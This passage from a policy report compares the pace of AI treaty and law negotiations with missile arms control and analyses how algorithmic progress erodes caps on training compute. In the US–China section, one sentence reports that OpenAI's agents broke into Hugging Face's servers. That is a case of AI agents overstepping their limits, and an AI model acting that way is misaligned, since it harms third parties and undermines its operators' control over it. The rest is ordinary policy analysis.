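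SALT I had a chance to stop MIRVs partly because they were adopted slowly. The United States tested them for two years, and a ban during that time would have left its armed forces with an unfinished weapon. By contrast, an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, and it may be weeks before any foreign government knows the model exists.

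## How long negotiations about AI have taken so far

Governments have been discussing AI since 2014, and those discussions, like missile treaties, are a guide to how long an AI agreement might take. Four processes have gone on long enough to compare: talks between the United States and China, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a Council of Europe convention and the European Union's AI Act. None of them has capped how capable a model may become or how much computing power a company may use to train it.

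### The United States and China, 2023–2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 15 November 2023 that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. They issued no joint statement. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the American side had raised Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

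Biden and Xi did reach one substantive agreement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, a year and a day after their Woodside summit, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is only politically binding. Better models won't make it obsolete, but it is narrow. It covers the decision to launch but not the software that might sort incoming warnings or recommend targets beforehand. The agreement took a year even though it required very little of the United States, which had already adopted the same rule as its own policy in 2022.

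The next agreement came 22 months later, under Donald Trump, and the final bargaining took less than a week. The weekend before Xi's state visit in September 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. There, American officials proposed a dialogue and a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The two governments had agreed to both by the end of the visit.

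The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange by November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two agreements but called the technology AI. Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

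The United States and China could agree so fast partly because they left the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Eight weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July looks like an obvious candidate for an alert, but it involved an American company's models and another company's servers, and Washington might well have decided that it did not concern China.

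Bessent raised expectations for November in a speech on the 10th, when he said the dialogue would share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement, one requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" and the other requiring a human to be involved before any "major military operation" starts. The second version would leave armies free to automate a great deal.

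The Chinese account doesn't confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article mentions no agreement on military AI. Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Benton, 2026). Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Until both governments publish the same text, it is safer to treat the understanding as Bessent's description of a conversation than as a second Lima statement.

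Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a session of the new dialogue, so they don't show whether the promised November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these agreements limits AI development in either country. Lonergan writes that the dialogue and the channel include no enforcement or verification, would not restrain innovation, and are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation, which may make them worth having. But the American government did more to constrain Chinese AI by acting alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

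In the 36 months between Woodside and Shenzhen, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose roughly 400-fold, from about 4 minutes to 27 hours.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

States first discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human control at a UN meeting in Geneva in May 2014. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework agreement whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and incendiaries. A formal group of government experts began work in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an instrument by the end of 2026.

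The deadline fell at a review conference that opened on 16 November 2026. By the middle of that week, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so the 98 could not outvote the United States, Russia and Israel, which opposed binding rules.

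*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the last night of negotiations. The majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year. On Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with the same provisions but no mention of a protocol. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an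 instrument".

Participants disagreed about how much this achieved. According to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body concerned with the laws of war, described it as a failure to launch negotiations. Løvold criticizes the outcome, but its wording supports the critics. The parties have a two-year timetable but have not agreed on whether the result will be binding, and any one of them can still block it.

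The missile treaties were timed from the opening of formal negotiations, which have not yet begun for autonomous weapons. Governments have spent 150 months on the stage before formal negotiations, which took 35 months for SALT I. In 2014 the most impressive AI systems labelled photographs, and most delegates were discussing weapons that might exist one day. By the time of the review conference, there was growing alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, which, like MIRVs, had appeared while talks were under way.

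The delay arose because a few large arms producers wanted to keep the option of attacking without human control, not because AI was advancing too quickly. About 100 states were ready to negotiate a rule that a human must control each attack, and such a rule would not go out of date as AI advanced. The same convention banned blinding lasers in October 1995, after the United States dropped its opposition, which suggests that the consensus rule does not prevent agreement when the main military powers have little to lose.

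Some observers now want states to negotiate outside the weapons convention, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to write that treaty in October 1996, after talks under the convention had disappointed them, and they signed it 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Willing governments could probably negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons just as fast, but it would initially bind mostly countries that do not lead in the technology.

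### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, set up a committee in 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee began drafting in April 2022, with the EU and eleven non-member states taking part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council had just expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and China was not involved.

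Delegates finished the text of the Council of Europe's AI convention in March 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. Drafting and approval took 29 months, about as long as the SALT I negotiations. Including the preparatory committee's work, the process took almost five years.

OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 within the first year of drafting. The delegates didn't have to start again after either release, because the convention is a framework agreement with no list of models and no technical limits. Governments that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Each government chooses how to meet these commitments.

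The convention has large exceptions. It leaves out national defence and most research and development, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Its duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the same duties or deal with the risks by some other means, a compromise reached after the United States and others resisted direct obligations on business. A government could therefore comply fully while its companies trained models of any size.

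The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. That is a low threshold for a treaty with so many participants, but the convention was still not in force at the end of 2025, almost 16 months after the signing ceremony. This is not unusual compared with the missile treaties, since START I took 40 months to enter into force after it was signed. But it shows that parliaments can take more than a year to ratify even a convention that asks little of its parties.

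### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It is a law rather than a treaty, but 27 governments had to negotiate it with each other and with the European Parliament. It is also the only one of the four texts under which a public authority can fine AI companies.

The Commission's draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It placed few or no new rules on most other uses. This approach made sense for software built for one purpose, but general-purpose models did not fit the draft's categories, just as the cruise missile did not fit the categories that the SALT II negotiators had started with. A general-purpose model can screen applicants, write poems and debug code, and its developer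 may not know which of these a customer intends to do.

Some governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. Drafts from late 2021 onward mentioned general-purpose AI, but when the governments adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they left the Commission to write the detailed rules for it later. Within months that postponement looked untenable, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on the developers of the underlying models.

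The effort to add rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had young AI companies they hoped would compete with American ones. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The law requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, identified partly by training compute, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

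| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Political agreement, with rules for general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk rules | 63 |
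| December 2027 | Latest date for those rules in the Commission's postponement proposal | 79 |

The governments and the Parliament needed about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for a kind of product that the first draft had left out. That is fast by the standards of arms control, since SALT II's negotiators took more than four years to agree on how to treat cruise missiles. But the rules took another 20 months to apply. Over roughly that period, the best time horizon rose from about 4 minutes, for GPT-4, to more than three and a half hours, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the rules took effect. The duties still fit the newer models because they require developers to look for serious risks without specifying what a model must be able to do before it is dangerous.

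The older part of the law is taking longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The main reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show they complied. Chatbots had little to do with the delay. Writing testable standards for uses that were widely expected in 2021 has taken longer than agreeing on general duties for models that few people expected then. On the proposed timetable, employers would face rules on hiring software 79 months after the Commission first proposed them, which is as long as the SALT II negotiations took.

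### Speed and constraint compared

| Agreement or process | Form | Months | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Dialogue | Under 1 from the American proposal, 34 from Woodside | None |
| US–China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Political statement | 12 from Woodside | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | 29 to signature, not in force 16 months later | Indirect, through national law |
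| EU AI Act | Law | 39 to entry into force | Duties to test, document and report, with fines |
| UN autonomous weapons talks | No agreed form | 150 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty | None |

In the first four rows, the agreements that took longer to negotiate are also more demanding. The UN talks have taken the longest and produced the least, so more time does not by itself lead to a stronger agreement.

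The voting rules account for much of the difference between the AI Act and the UN talks. EU governments can pass a law like the AI Act with the votes of 15 of the 27 states, provided those states hold 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together could make the law harder to pass, but no government could block it alone, and they all knew this. In the UN talks in Geneva, Russia alone could hold up agreement until the wording changed. EU members also share a court, a regulator and trade rules, so they had less reason to fear that a neighbour would cheat. The United States and China have no such arrangements, and each could veto any agreement between them.

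The AI Act reaches beyond Europe, since an American or Chinese company that sells a model there has to comply. But, like the Council of Europe convention, it exempts military and national security uses. Rival governments would most want a treaty to cover those uses, but they would also be most reluctant to have them inspected.

AI progress badly disrupted only one of the four negotiations, the one over the AI Act, where negotiators tried to specify which systems needed which rules. The Lima statement and the Council of Europe convention avoided this problem by setting principles, and the UN talks never got far enough to face it. A treaty limiting AI development would have to be at least as specific as the AI Act, and each government negotiating it would have a veto, as in the UN talks in Geneva.

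## Whether limits on computing power hold while AI improves

Several proposals for limiting AI development would cap training compute, much as SALT capped missile launchers, because chips are easier to count than AI abilities are to measure. A treaty could forbid training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, and each side could check compliance by monitoring the other's data centres that are large enough for such a run.

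*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what such a scheme would need. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI development. States would ban training above the cap, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and inspect one another's sites. The scheme fails if developers can train advanced models on small, unmonitored clusters, or if models trained under the cap are dangerous anyway, and better training methods make both more likely.

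### How fast the inputs grow

Computing power grows more slowly than AI ability, but still quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Computing power at the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for electrical power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

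| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best time horizon | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 320-fold |
| Compute used to train notable models | 6 months | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 20-fold |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 10 months | 2.3-fold | 8-fold |

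For comparison, the Soviet land-based missile force grew by about half during the 30 months of SALT I.

Companies can also build a data centre faster than governments usually negotiate a treaty. The quickest data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Most large sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. In November 2026 the largest site was Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, which had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

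Advanced chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A government could not create its own secret supply of advanced chips during a year or two of talks, so a limit on new chips could hold for a long time.

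It would not affect the chips that companies already own, which generally last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 3,200 H100s, or one in every 4,700 of the stock, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

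Such a run would need about 4.5 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which roughly double the power the chips draw. This is less than half a percent of New Carlisle's supply. Satellites can easily find the giant sites, but they could miss one just large enough to reach the cap.

### What a fixed cap is worth later

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year. A developer who stays under a fixed cap *C* can then build, after *t* years, a model that would originally have taken this much compute:

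*C* × *g*ᵗ

To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap to:

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ

For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the results over the lengths of time used earlier are as follows.

| Time since the cap | *g* | What the cap is worth in the original methods | Cap needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 12 months | 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
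| 30 months | 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| 30 months | 10 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 79 months | 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| 79 months | 10 | 3.8 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |

After 30 months, the number of chips needed falls from 3,200 to about 200 if *g* is 3, and to about 10 if *g* is 10. Inspectors might find 200 chips, but 10 would fit in a cupboard. After 79 months, a single chip could do the job in seven months if *g* is 3, and in under two hours if *g* is 10. Nobody expects to train a model as good as GPT-4 that quickly on one chip, so a rate of 10 can't last 79 months. The cap would become very hard to check well before that point.

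The time it takes a cap to lose a factor of ten, in years, is:

*t* = 1 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

This comes to 25 months if *g* is 3 and a little under 7 months if *g* is 60, the two ends of Barnett's range for past progress.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The studies behind this range measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on language models released between 2012 and 2023. They studied only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason at length.

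The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training. Scher took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' index, picked out the models that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The rate ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

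One reader objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were skewing Scher's estimates, which vary widely. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the objection and agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress, but still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

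Between these two, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, *A*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*A* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in ability from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of:

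*g* = *e*^(Δ*b* ÷ *k*)

With Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, *g* is about 6. *k* is the weak point because it is in an exponent and the researchers could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The first family alone gives a *g* of 5, the second 4 and the third 20.

Ho reviewed all this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho conceded that the evidence was poor and that the guess might change from day to day.

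| Estimate | *g* | Months for a cap to lose a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper, pre-training only | 3 | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 15 |
| Ho's later best guess | 10 | 12 |
| Scher's median | 16 | 10 |
| Scher's weighted average | 60 | 7 |

Not all of these rates would apply under a cap. Scher measured catching up, which is easier than reaching an ability for the first time. Once a laboratory has trained a large model, others can use its answers to train a smaller one that does nearly as well, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied, using 3% of the compute. If a cap held, nobody would train larger models for others to copy, and new abilities would probably arrive more slowly. Existing abilities would still spread quickly, because companies have already trained dozens of models above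 10²⁵ FLOP and could keep copying from them. A government that wants to keep an existing ability away from small groups should therefore plan for the faster rates.

### Whether a cap would slow the methods too

In the erosion formula, *g* is a constant that a cap does not affect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give good reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

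The researchers began with a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer parts saved less than a factor of two. With all the improvements together, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the design that dominated language processing before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the researchers could explain a total gain of less than 100-fold, while the 2024 paper implied 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

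They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extended the curves to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more as compute grows.

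On this account, much of what looks like steady invention comes from spending more compute on a few good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with compute held at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might improve efficiency only about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, developers under a cap would need nearly eight years to get ten times as much from the same compute. A cap could also prevent discoveries, since a method that works well only at large scale may look useless in small tests. The researchers conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

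However, their experiments did not test a cap. The largest model had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Ho points out that they had to extend their curves across about five orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on training data, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the progress, and observed in early 2026 that models' abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

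A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is a billion times higher than 10¹⁶. If somebody invented a successor to the transformer, developers could immediately use it in training runs at the cap and get most of the benefit of scale. A cap on each training run also does not limit the number of runs a company can do. The stock of chips in January 2026 could have completed more than 4,500 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days, which would allow plenty of experiments.

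The same paper gives another reason to distrust any single value of *g*. A series of modern models trained on increasing amounts of compute improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but when measured against ordinary transformers, it stops improving after an initial twofold gain. A high rate in the past therefore doesn't guarantee a high rate in the future. These results make a *g* of 60 look implausible for new abilities under a working cap, but a government would take a large risk by assuming that *g* would fall to nearly 1.

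### Longer reasoning and scattered training

A training cap does not limit how long a trained model can work on a problem, and reasoning models get better results without further training by working longer before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost more to run. One such advance would therefore weaken a cap about as much as two years of progress at a *g* of 3.

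Barnett suggests that governments might then have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. If dangerous amounts of reasoning needed a large cluster, inspectors would already be watching it. But Scher argues that running costs are usually small compared with the budgets of people who want to do harm, citing a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Hardware is also improving fastest at running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

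Developers could also split a training run among many small sites. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, which is one reason companies build such large data centres, but researchers keep finding ways to train over slower links. Barnett cites a group that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, using computers whose owners did not have to trust one another. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. They could also monitor smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more sites.

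In *Part III* of a study of security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that anyone will ever use large numbers of home computers to train models that are very powerful relative to the best of their time. This is less reassuring for a fixed cap, because people using scattered machines would only have to reach the level that the cap was meant to prevent. If that took 3,200 chips and governments monitored every cluster above 100, someone evading the cap would need at least 32 hidden sites. After 30 months at a *g* of 10, one small site would be enough.

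### Chips already sold

Any scheme to limit computing power would have to start by counting and locating AI chips. Aarne and Petrie think governments could find most of them fairly easily from manufacturers' sales records, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips and keep them in large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Its public map of data centres covers about 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, which is encouraging because Epoch AI is a private group with no right to inspect the sites.

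Aarne and Petrie accept that nobody could prove that a government had no secret data centre, particularly if it could make its companies falsify their records. Barnett adds that states might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Smuggling has already left some chips untracked. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged the co-founder of a computer company with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia technology to China, according to a news report that Barnett cites. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so if the charge is correct, the shipments probably contained tens of thousands of them.

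Algorithmic progress makes the census harder to rely on each year. Suppose it misses 3,000 chips when the treaty is signed. That would be a good result, because training a model at the cap would take 3,200. Thirty months later, even at a *g* of 3, the same chips could train about 15 equally capable models at the same time.

### The thresholds in European and American law

Two compute thresholds already exist in law. One is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". This presumption triggers extra duties. When negotiators agreed on the rule in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Developers now rarely publish their training compute, so nobody outside the companies has an exact count, but it must be considerably higher today.

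President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before any publicly known model had passed that threshold. xAI's Grok 3 probably passed it the next month. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the compute used to train a typical leading model rises from the European threshold to the American one in about 20 months.

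Better methods let developers train capable models with less compute than the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025. Scher lists it at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, and it scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis' index. GPT-4, which probably took about five times as much compute, scored 21.5. The DeepSeek estimate covers mainly pre-training and leaves out any compute that went into other models it may have learned from, so the real saving could be smaller. Even so, the AI Act's presumption applies to GPT-4 but not to the higher-scoring DeepSeek model.

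An outdated computing threshold is manageable in the EU. The European Commission can change the figure without a new law, and it can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it considers the model risky enough. A company whose model exceeds the threshold has to do more testing and paperwork but can still sell it. A treaty that banned training above 10²⁵ FLOP would lack this flexibility. It would forbid models that had become ordinary while allowing more capable ones trained with less computing power.

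### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

American export controls are a better guide to how companies behave when a threshold decides what they may sell. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast they calculate and one on how fast their links carry data to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later sold a version of the H100 with slower links, called the H800.

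The government closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the limit on links between chips and restricting chips by their computing performance alone. The change took a year, even though the government had no foreign government to consult. In that time, Chinese companies bought large numbers of the modified chips, and DeepSeek later used about 2,000 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses that model as a real example of how much better methods can improve AI while compute stays fixed.

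Aarne and Petrie judge that the 2023 revision covered the relevant chips, after which smuggling replaced legal workarounds. That is a little generous, because Nvidia soon designed the H20, which did far less arithmetic than the H100 but moved data in and out of memory faster. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, just as reasoning models were making that second use more important. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but reversed the decision within months. By May 2026 it had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, according to a Reuters report that Barnett cites. The H200 is an improved version of the H100, a chip that the original rule had kept out of China.

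In some of these changes, Washington relaxed the rules because its policy had shifted, not because of redesigned chips. A treaty would at least make that harder to do alone. But it would also make gaps harder to close, because any revision would need the consent of the other side, which might be benefiting from the gap.

### How much time a cap buys

How long a cap lasts depends on its margin, *M*, the number of times more compute than the cap a dangerous model would need with present methods:

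*t* = log *M* ÷ log *g*

| Margin | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 24 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 75 months | 36 months | 20 months |

Nobody can say in advance how much compute will produce a dangerous model, so nobody knows the margin. Barnett argues that governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it, and should therefore act early. MIRI would like governments to act early in any case, but the uncertainty is real. It favours starting with a low cap, because governments can always raise a cap later but cannot undo the spread of a method.

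The margin also starts to shrink as soon as negotiators choose the cap's level, before the treaty enters into force. New START took 21 months from first talks to entry into force. Over that time, the margin would shrink by a factor of 7 at a *g* of 3 and by a factor of 56 at a *g* of 10. A tenfold margin set at the start of the talks would be mostly or entirely gone before the cap took effect, so negotiators would do better to settle its level last.

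Aarne and Petrie respond to the general worry that these limits will erode. They argue that better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so whoever has the most compute stays ahead and can use stronger models to defend against weaker ones. They conclude that governments need to control only the moving frontier, not keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever. That may work for an agreement that lets some developers continue under supervision, but under a cap that binds everyone, nobody would have the stronger models needed for defense.

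Governments need to be able to lower a cap on computing power within months at most, and inspectors need to be able to check smaller clusters as the cap falls. The chip census has to come first, because more chips reach more owners with every month of delay. If a dangerous model appears despite the cap, governments will also have to monitor how people run models. This is much harder, since Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Finke points out that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, because data and methods would keep improving. Barnett believes that holding AI back for more than a few months would also require some restrictions on research.

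Without such restrictions, a cap with a margin between 10 and 100 would last one to four years if *g* is between 3 and 10. Governments could use that time to negotiate a more durable agreement if they did not spend most of it agreeing on the cap.

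## Treaties whose technical lists can change without ratification

Governments could not lower a compute cap within months if every new figure had to go back to the US Senate and other national legislatures. Some treaties avoid this by putting numbers or lists in a technical annex, which member states can change by a quicker procedure than the treaty itself. Each state consents to the procedure when it ratifies the treaty, and later changes bind it without a new vote in its legislature. START I and New START gave joint commissions a limited power to make such changes. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties went further, and member states have changed important limits or lists under both.

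### How the ozone treaty turned a cut into a ban

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam until scientists found that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework agreement that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific limits to later agreements. Its parties promised to take "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on research, but they did not limit any chemical. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, on 16 September 1987.

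A framework can take longer to lead to limits. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but the protocol that set the first binding limits on emissions entered into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* froze developed countries' use of CFCs at the 1986 level and required them to halve it by mid-1998. Within months of the signing, scientists established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and halving CFC use no longer looked like enough. The parties could respond quickly because the protocol provides two ways to change its rules.

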